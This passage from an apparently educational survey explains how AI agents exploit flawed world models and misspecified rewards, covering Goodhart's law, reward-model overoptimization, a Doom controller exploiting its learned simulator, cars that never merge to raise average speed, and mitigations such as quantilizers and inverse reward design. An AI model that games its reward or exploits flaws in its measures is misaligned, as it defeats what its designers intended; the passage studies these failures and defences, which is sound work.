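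The standard bound is too pessimistic for large errors because its proof lets the model misplace another 1 per cent of the probability at every step, without end. After 100 steps, this adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the predicted and the true distribution over states. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives, which leads to the bound

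1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

No smaller bound is possible. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step in a room it never leaves, but its model includes a 1 in 100 chance per step of falling down a staircase and earning nothing from then on. The true value of the robot's policy is 100 and the predicted value is 50.3, so the difference is exactly the amount in the table.

These figures concern the value of one policy. An agent that plans with the model can lose up to twice as much, because the model may overrate the policy the agent chooses and underrate the one it should have chosen. Lobel and Parr show this with the same three-part split used earlier for reward errors. With an ε_T of 0.001, the agent can lose up to about 9.4 points, and at 0.02 even the improved bound guarantees almost nothing. Reducing the error takes a lot of data. If an action leads to either of two states with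 equal probability, estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.0005 takes about a million trials, and the lemma requires this accuracy for every action in every state.

### A safe planning horizon

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) instead examines whether the model ranks policies in the right order. It defines a model as exploitable if the model reverses the true order of some pair of policies, applying Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards to transition models.

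Their theorem for agents that may act at random also carries over to models of the world. Apart from trivial cases in which every policy has the same value, only a model that ranks all policies correctly is unexploitable. The proof had to be different because a policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities. It shows that if no small change to any policy raises its value in the model while lowering its true value, or the reverse, the two rankings must be the same. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies helps less here than it did for rewards, since a counterexample shows that every non-trivial model with a different ranking may still be exploitable.

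A reversal may of course be too small to matter. Suppose we tolerate reversals unless the two policies differ by more than ε in reality and by more than ε the other way in the model. For a reversal that large, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. The improved simulation lemma rules this out if the effective horizon is no longer than

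H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2,

where δ is the probability misplaced per step, or half of ε_T. For a tolerance of 1 point, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An agent whose model misplaces 1 in 100 can then safely plan about 11 steps ahead. At 1 in 2,000 the safe horizon is about 46 steps, and at one in a million it is about 1,000.

A short horizon also has a drawback, because it changes the agent's objective. With a discount factor of one half or less (an effective horizon of at most two steps), the vacuum cleaner left square B dirty even though its model was perfect.

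### Choosing the highest estimate

The simulation lemma describes the worst case, but a model can still do harm when its errors are random and as often too low as too high. Such errors average out for a plan fixed in advance. But an agent that plans picks the option with the highest estimate, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three alternatives that are all worth exactly zero. The estimate of each one's value has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that alternative and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. The average disappointment rises to about 1.54 with ten alternatives and about 2.51 with a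 hundred.

In this example the curse causes only disappointment, because every choice was equally good. It leads to bad choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose an agent correctly values a familiar plan at 10. It also considers unfamiliar plans that are really worth 8 each, which it estimates with independent errors of the same kind as before. With one unfamiliar plan, the agent wrongly prefers it only about 2 per cent of the time. With a hundred, the highest estimate averages 10.5, and the agent abandons the familiar plan about 90 per cent of the time, losing 2 points whenever it does. The agent loses more because it searched through more plans, even though the model's errors are no larger than before.

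Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose the agent expected unfamiliar plans to be worth about 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It should then move only a fifth of the way from 8 towards each estimate. An estimate of 10.5 becomes 8.5, so the agent keeps to the familiar plan. The correction works only if the prior belief is roughly right.

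### Training inside a learned simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) gives a well-known example from a version of the video game Doom. The agent must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. The measure is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of an agent moving at random in a game. They trained one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. The second network served as a simulator, and they trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside it, using an evolutionary algorithm to maximize survival time.

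In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing in some runs. If a fireball started to form anyway, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller had unusually good access to the simulator's flaws because it received the network's hidden state as an input, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory.

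Ha and Schmidhuber could vary the amount of randomness in the simulator with a setting called the temperature. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game over 100 runs:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

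Moving at random scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with almost perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had no reason to learn to dodge. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of exploitation, because the controller had to find the movements that made them vanish.

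Raising the temperature made the simulated game more random. This made the tricks less reliable and forced the controller to learn to dodge, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn from. Simulated scores fell as the temperature rose, so finding the best temperature required tests in the real game.

### Current methods

In model-based reinforcement learning, agents learn a model and use it to plan or to train a policy. Researchers in this field treat errors in the model as a central problem, and much of their work limits where the agent can rely on its model, or for how long.

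One approach is to keep the imagined runs short so that errors have less time to build up, following the reasoning behind the safe horizon. *AcceRL* (2026), a training system for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, starts its imagined runs from states the robot actually reached and cuts them off after a fixed number of steps.

Another approach makes the agent avoid situations where its model's predictions are uncertain. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) lists several such methods from 2020 and 2021. One, MOPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the model's uncertainty. In the example with a hundred unfamiliar plans, a penalty of one standard deviation would reduce the best-looking estimate from 10.5 to 9.5, and the agent would usually stay with the familiar plan.

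*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) tests such penalties in a learned model of a four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the learned model but visited more states where the model was uncertain. Stronger penalties narrowed the gap between the imagined return and the return in a separate physics simulation, but also lowered the imagined reward. The paper also proposes stopping imagined runs when uncertainty becomes too high instead of after a fixed number of steps. This change made no clear difference to the policies, though its main aim was to train the model more efficiently.

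Penalties have two weaknesses. The agent rejects unfamiliar plans that are better, and it is protected only if the model's uncertainty is high where its errors are large. Several networks trained on the same data may all make the same wrong prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber had already noted that uncertainty estimates helped in an earlier system but did not fully solve the problem.

If the agent can still collect data, it may do better to visit the uncertain states and correct its model. Kearns and Singh's algorithm merged all the poorly known states into one imaginary state with no way out, then computed policies for two purposes. To find a policy that earned a good reward, it gave the imaginary state no reward, so the policy tended to avoid it. To find a policy that gathered new information, it gave that state the maximum reward and every other state none. *Optimistic World Models* (2026)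 takes the second idea further by deliberately biasing a learned model towards outcomes with high rewards, so that the agent tries them. Overestimates are useful here because the agent learns from trying these outcomes whether the model was right, but the same bias would be dangerous in an agent that had to act on its first plan.

### Robust agents and causal models

A simple agent can avoid these errors by having no model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from an agent's direct interaction with it. The three-rule vacuum cleaner works this way, although it fails when its designer's assumptions are wrong. Two theorems from Google DeepMind show that more versatile agents must learn about their environment, whatever their architecture.

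In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that still perform well when their environment changes. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which others, together with the probabilities involved. A distribution shift is an outside change to some of the variables, such as fixing one at a certain value. Shifts may also occur at random with given probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred and makes one decision without retraining. If it decides optimally under all such shifts, then for almost all tasks its decisions determine the whole causal model of the variables that affect utility, including variables it never observes. If its regret is at most δ under every shift, its decisions determine an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

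The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must decide whether to send a cleaner to a room it cannot see. Sending the cleaner gains 1 point if the floor is dirty and loses 1 if it is clean. We want to know the probability p that the floor is dirty after someone opens the window. We tell the agent that someone will tip dirt onto the floor with probability q, and will otherwise open the window. Sending the cleaner then gains q + (1 − q)(2p − 1) points on average. If p is 0.2, this average is negative when q is below 0.375 and positive when q is above 0.375. An optimal agent therefore changes its decision at 0.375, and we can use that value to calculate that p is 0.2. An agent with some regret may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the calculation less exact.

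Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a sufficiently accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under these shifts. However, their result requires the agent to cope with a very large set of shifts, and an agent that copes with fewer may need to know less. It also covers only tasks, such as diagnosis or classification, in which the decision does not change the environment variables that determine utility. It therefore does not apply to the ten-step vacuum world, although they expect that the theorem can be extended.

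### General agents and predictive models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents whose actions change the environment. Here the environment stays the same, but the agent must pursue many different goals. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The theorem assumes that:

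- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent observes the state fully;
- the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- for every goal of up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

For n greater than 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

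√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is one half and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 51 sub-goals and 0.01 for goals with 5,001. An agent that achieves half the best possible success rate needs to handle goals about twice as long for the same accuracy. The bound is loose for nearly optimal agents, whose error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

Richens and colleagues extract the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a worn wheel means that each attempt to cross from A to B works with probability 0.7. We let a robot choose between two tasks over 100 attempts, which are to succeed at most k times or more than k times. An optimal robot picks the second task when k is small and the first when k is large, and it switches at around 70. Dividing the switching point by the number of attempts gives an estimate of the probability,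 which becomes more precise with more attempts. The estimate is less precise if the robot may fall short of the best success rate, because it can then choose either task when k is close to 70, where the two are almost equally likely to succeed.

Richens and colleagues ran their experiments in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents broke the third assumption because they failed completely at some goals. The models recovered from their policies were still accurate on average, and the average error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

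The theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, its policy may reveal nothing about any transition probability, even if the policy is optimal for all such goals. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The theorem also does not apply to an agent built for a single measure. The vacuum cleaner with three suitable rules scores 17 out of 17 under M2 from its usual start, but nobody could work out from those rules how often Suck fails.

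Saying that an agent "contains" a model means that its policy carries enough information for someone to reconstruct the transition probabilities by querying it at length. This does not imply that the agent uses these probabilities to plan, or stores them in a form we would recognise as a model.

Even a very capable agent may have a poor model of rare events, because the error can be large compared with a small probability. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 2,000 risk of falling down the stairs at each step. For an optimal agent, the bound doesn't guarantee that we can tell this risk from no risk until the goals have about 4,000 sub-goals. With a discount factor of 0.99, ignoring such a risk can change the value of a policy by almost 5 points out of 100.

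## How hard the agent optimises

A faulty measure that does little harm when an agent searches a few outcomes can do great harm when it searches many. Suppose a measure scores every outcome correctly except one in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the highest score. An agent that looks at five random outcomes and picks the one with the best score will choose a worthless outcome about once in 2,000 attempts. With the same measure, and so the same average error, an agent that looks at 100,000 random outcomes will almost always find a worthless one and pick it.

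### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, about statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

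- Regressional: choosing a high score also means choosing a high error, as in the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: the highest scores lie outside the conditions in which the measure tracked the goal. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer.
- Causal: an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks does not teach them anything.
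- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt in order to clean it up again is doing much the same as the cobra breeders.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimise a language model against its scores. Because people's judgements are expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The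 gold score was the intended measure, and the proxy score was the stated one.

They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured the distance from the initial policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold score closely followed

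- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and takes about 2.7 times that distance to return to zero. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

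| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which raised the peak gold score. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference to where the gold score peaked.

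Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for a similar gain. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise. Penalising the KL divergence during training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

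Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal errors. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but an optimised model may write answers so long that extra length no longer helps. If the proxy score is instead the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra proxy point raises the gold score by half a point on average. Optimising harder then never lowers the expected gold score, so regressional errors of this kind cannot explain the decline.

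The experiment left out any difference between people's judgements and what they want. The models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues said their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Later work on the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the reinforcement learning formula still fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent overoptimisation.

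Gao and colleagues had found no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can improve on the base by more than

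σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K follows from an inequality for relative entropy, which bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Setting t to √(2K)/σ gives a bound of σ√(2K). The limit from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest.

If p is 1, the limit from the data is 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 300 times as much data raises it by only a third. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further from the base cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance. The formula levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves fall, because it describes the best possible use of the comparisons, and an agent that trusts a flawed proxy can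 do worse.

### Abrupt changes with capability

The curves so far are smooth, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that the intended score can also drop suddenly as agents become more capable. They trained agents on nine faulty measures in four simulations, which covered traffic, pandemic regulations, insulin doses and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also tried longer training, finer control of actions and better observations.

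The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those a new kind of behaviour appeared at some threshold. In one simulation, cars had to join a motorway from a slip road. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged.

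When the performance measure is the average speed of all cars, a car can score higher by waiting than by merging. In an invented example, if one car merges with 20 others and all 21 then drive at 27 metres per second, the average speed is 27. If the car waits and the others drive at 30, the average is 28.6, although the passenger in the waiting car never arrives.

The stated and intended rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases, so checking the measure against ordinary behaviour would often have given no warning. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector had at least one task on which it rated a bad policy more suspicious than a good one less than 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time.

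Greater capability did not always do harm. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks both flew better and scored more points in the game. Gao and colleagues found that the larger of their two language models overoptimised no more than the smaller one. Extra capability is dangerous when it lets an agent score in a harmful way that weaker agents could not, and a smooth trend among weaker agents can't rule that out.

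### A geometric explanation and a stopping rule

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts (how often it takes each action in each state). The possible points form a convex shape with flat faces and sharp corners. Since value is linear in these counts, each reward has one direction in which value rises fastest. The angle between the directions for the stated and intended rewards measures the error in the stated reward.

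The policy starts inside the shape, and training moves it in the stated direction. This also raises the intended value if the angle between the stated and intended directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue in the same direction, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the stated value, but this may lower the intended value.

For example, a robot might have up to 10 minutes to divide between a kitchen and a bedroom. The stated reward is 3 points per minute in the kitchen and 2 in the bedroom, and the intended reward is 2 in the kitchen and 3 in the bedroom. The angle between these two reward vectors is about 23 degrees.

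| Stage | Kitchen (minutes) | Bedroom (minutes) | Stated value | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Time limit reached | 5.6 | 4.4 | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| Fully optimised | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 |

At first the robot spends more time in both rooms. Once it has no spare time, it can raise the stated value only by moving time from the bedroom to the other room.

The stated value rises more slowly after each such turn, and Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on this. Let θ be the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the stated and true rewards. Their rule stops training when the next step would raise the stated value, per unit of distance moved, by less than sin θ times the length of the stated reward vector. A step that gains less than this points so far from the stated direction that it would lower the value of some reward within θ of the stated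 one.

In the example, the vector (3, 2) has length 3.61 and sin θ is 0.385, so the threshold is 1.39. The gain per unit of distance is 3.61 before the robot reaches its time limit and 0.71 afterwards. Since 0.71 is below the threshold, the rule stops training at the limit, where the intended value is 24.4.

This caution can make the agent stop too early. If the kitchen were really worth 4 points per minute and the bedroom 1, the angle would be about 20 degrees and the rule would stop at the same point, even though continuing would raise the intended value from 26.8 to 40.

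Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees. Without it, the intended value rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of world. It also needs a θ at least as large as the true angle, and visit counts are hard to estimate in large environments.

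### Heavy-tailed errors

A more common precaution is to subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence from a base policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail if the errors in the stated reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than exponentially as t grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, because this probability shrinks much faster for them.

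Consider a reward that is too high by more than t with probability 1/t² under the base policy. An answer overrated by more than a million points then turns up once in a trillion. Let the agent give such an answer once in a thousand times and otherwise follow the base policy. Its average score rises by about 1,000 or more, but the KL divergence is only

0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) − 0.001 ≈ 0.02,

so an ordinary penalty hardly matters. The agent is barely more useful than before, since 999 answers in 1,000 come from the base policy. By looking for even larger errors and using them less often, it can raise its score without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1, the inequality σ√(2K) shows that a KL divergence of 0.02 could raise the average error by at most 0.2.

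Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high utility. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they caution that heavy tails are common in real-world applications, so future sources of reward may have them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error determines whether optimising too hard is useless or harmful.

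### Distance from the baseline

Errors cannot have heavy tails if the stated and intended rewards are both bounded. For this case, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple bound on the proxy gap, which is a policy's stated value minus its intended value. If the error always lies in an interval of width W, moving from the base policy changes the gap by at most

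W√(KL/2).

The change in the average error is at most W times the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2).

When both rewards lie between 0 and 1, W is at most 2, so a KL divergence of 0.02 can change the gap by at most 0.2. The bound soon becomes useless as the divergence grows. Best-of-20 sampling can have a KL divergence of about 2, for which the bound allows a change of 2, the largest possible.

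Wahi also gives a more general bound. If the gap at distance r from the base is at most ε(r), and ε never decreases as r grows, then no policy within distance D has a gap above ε(D). Applying this bound to a real evaluator still requires finding a suitable ε.

Moving a policy further from its base policy does not always widen the gap between stated and true reward. In Wahi's counterexample, the base policy chooses equally among three worthless outputs, and the stated reward gives 1 point to the second, so the gap starts at 0.33. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 produces a KL divergence of 0.28 from the base policy and reduces the gap to 0.15. Raising the second output's probability to 0.4, mostly by lowering the third's, could produce a divergence of only 0.013 but increases the gap to 0.4.

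The shape of the curve also depends on which outputs have errors in their stated reward. Wahi calculated the effect of best-of-n on a set of five outputs. When the stated reward was too high for two rare outputs, the intended value rose from 0.31 to 0.68 before falling towards 0.10. When the largest error was on the most common output, the intended value fell from the start. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) that identifies other patterns besides the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery.

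These bounds apply to changes in behaviour, which can be large even if the change to the system looks small. Wahi describes a production system whose revised prompt used vocabulary that an automated judge rated more highly. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

### Quantilizers

A KL penalty fails against heavy-tailed errors because it averages the logarithms of probability ratios. In the example above, the agent made the overrated answers a billion times more likely, yet the average barely changed. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) instead limits how many times more likely the agent can make any answer.

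A quantilizer starts with a base distribution P over possible actions or plans, such as a record of what people do in the same situation. It ranks them by stated score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from what remains in proportion to P. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the version in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to P. The new distribution Q therefore never gives an action more than 1/q times its base probability. For any cost c(x) that is never negative,

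E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (P(x)/q)c(x) = E_P[c]/q.

With q = 0.01, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times the base's. If the base causes a serious accident once in a million uses, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is or which actions lead to it. A maximiser has no such guarantee, since it can put all its probability on an action that the base almost never takes.

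Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n samples, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it is under the base. Best-of-100 therefore satisfies the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but at n = 60,000 the bound allows a lot of harm.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base is. If the base causes an accident once in 50 uses, a factor of 100 allows the agent to cause one every time. The base must also be safe in the situation where the agent acts, and contain useful actions for the agent to select. Repeated use weakens the guarantee, because an agent that quantilizes separately at each of ten steps can make a sequence of actions up to 100¹⁰ times as likely. The designer should therefore apply the method to whole plans rather than to each step.

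*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting the amount of optimisation is worthwhile, because it restricts useful planning as much as harmful planning. It is more favourable to limiting the horizon over which training rewards an agent. It cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who found that short-sighted training combined with approval feedback avoided multi-step reward hacking. Karwowski and colleagues also found that intended value fell less in short-sighted agents. Either limit may cause an agent to miss good plans, but an agent with a short horizon can still optimise fully within it.

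### Robust optimisation over correlated proxies

A designer may know roughly how well the stated reward tracks the intended one under some reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use this knowledge to decide how far an agent should move from that policy. They assume the two rewards have correlation r over the situations and actions the reference policy produces. Their agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across every possible intended reward consistent with that correlation. It doesn't try to learn which of these rewards is correct.

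Rescale the stated reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let m be its average under the new policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the intended value improves on the reference policy by at least

rm − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

in units of the intended reward's standard deviation. Here χ² measures how much the two policies' visit frequencies differ. The term rm is the improvement that the correlation predicts, and the subtracted term allows for the worst possible error in the rest of the intended reward.

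We can apply this to a quantilizer in a one-step task. If the stated reward is normally distributed, the guarantees are:

| Fraction kept | Average stated reward | Guarantee if r = 0.9 | Guarantee if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | +0.46 | −0.12 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | +0.52 | −1.23 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | −1.78 | −6.97 |

With a correlation of 0.9, it is safe to keep the top tenth but not the top hundredth. With a correlation of 0.5, even keeping the top half could make the agent worse than the reference policy. These are worst cases, and most rewards with the same correlation would do better.

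The method refines ORPO (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025), which maximises the stated reward minus a penalty based on χ² alone. Liu and colleagues subtract m² inside the penalty, which lowers the penalty for changes that the stated reward accounts for. They report better worst-case returns than ORPO in five environments. Both methods require an estimate of r, and the correlation contains no information about situations that the reference policy never reaches. The theorem therefore applies only to policies that stay within the reference policy's range of behaviour.

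### Bounded optimality

Hardware limits optimisation whether or not the designer wants it to. Russell and Subramanian built this into their definition of the best agent. For a machine M and environment E, they call a program l bounded-optimal if it achieves

max over l in L_M of V(Agent(l, M), E),

where L_M is the set of programs that M can run, and Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results from running l on M. Time spent computing counts against the agent, so the best program depends on the machine as well as the measure.

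In the two-square vacuum world, one program scores all 9,765,625 ten-step plans before it moves. On a machine that can score a million plans per step, the program spends the whole run scoring plans and earns 0 under M2. On a machine ten times as fast, it finishes scoring during the first step and earns 15. The model-based rules earn 17 on either machine because their designer did the planning in advance.

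Finding the best program for a given machine is usually difficult, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine in all sufficiently hard environments.

If the designer has written down the wrong measure, an agent can meet either standard and still not do what the designer wanted. Under M1, the two reflex rules for sucking and dumping earn the maximum score with almost no computation, so they are bounded-optimal even on the slower machine.

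## Treating the stated measure as evidence

The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt takes M1 as the definition of success, although its designer was trying to describe something else. An agent could instead treat the stated measure as evidence about the intended one. Its objective would still be fixed, since it would always aim to score well under the intended measure, but it would be uncertain what that measure is and would plan accordingly.

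### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later meets lava, which she never considered, and may drive into it if it takes her reward literally.

A reward that penalised lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour in Alice's tests as the reward she wrote. The tests therefore give the robot no reason to think that she is indifferent to lava. To turn this into a calculation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

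P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V*(w̃, M̃)).

Here w* stands for the intended weights on the features of the terrain, w̃ for the weights Alice wrote down, and M̃ for her training environment. V* is the intended return of a robot that optimises the stated weights in that environment. The number β expresses how good a designer she is. If β is zero, she picks weights at random, and if it is large, she almost always picks the best ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of intended weights:

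P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*).

Suppose Alice's training map has two equally long routes to the target, one over dirt and one across three squares of grass. She can give grass a weight of −1 or +1, and she writes −1, so the robot takes the dirt route. If she really dislikes grass, the dirt route is 3 points better than the other, and with β = 1 she would write −1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95 per cent. If she likes grass, the probability that she would write −1 is about 5 per cent. A robot that started with even odds is now about 95 per cent sure that she dislikes grass. Its beliefs about lava have not changed, because no weight on lava would have affected the robot's route on the training map.

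The robot then has to plan with these beliefs. On a new map, it can take a four-step shortcut across one square of lava or a six-step detour over dirt, and each step costs 1 point. Suppose the intended weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The shortcut is then worth −14, −4 or +6. Its average is −4, while the detour is worth −6. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore crosses the lava, because averaging over possible rewards is the same as planning with the average reward. To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which is the detour.

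An agent that plans for the worst case needs a reference point against which to compare its plans. Suppose the vacuum cleaner thinks that its designer wants either M1 or M2. Cleaning both squares and stopping scores 2 under M1 and 17 under M2, while alternating Suck and Dump scores 5 under both. The worst-case score is 2 for the first plan and 5 for the second, so the cautious agent dumps dirt. Suppose instead that it compares each plan with the behaviour its designer saw in training, and that this behaviour was cleaning and stopping. Dumping then scores 3 points more under M1 but 12 fewer under M2, so the agent rejects it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results from average behaviour in the training environment, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

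### The lava experiment

They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The outcome was the proportion of test runs in which the robot entered lava. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot senses | How a literal reading can fail |
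|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | Nobody has tested the weight on lava |
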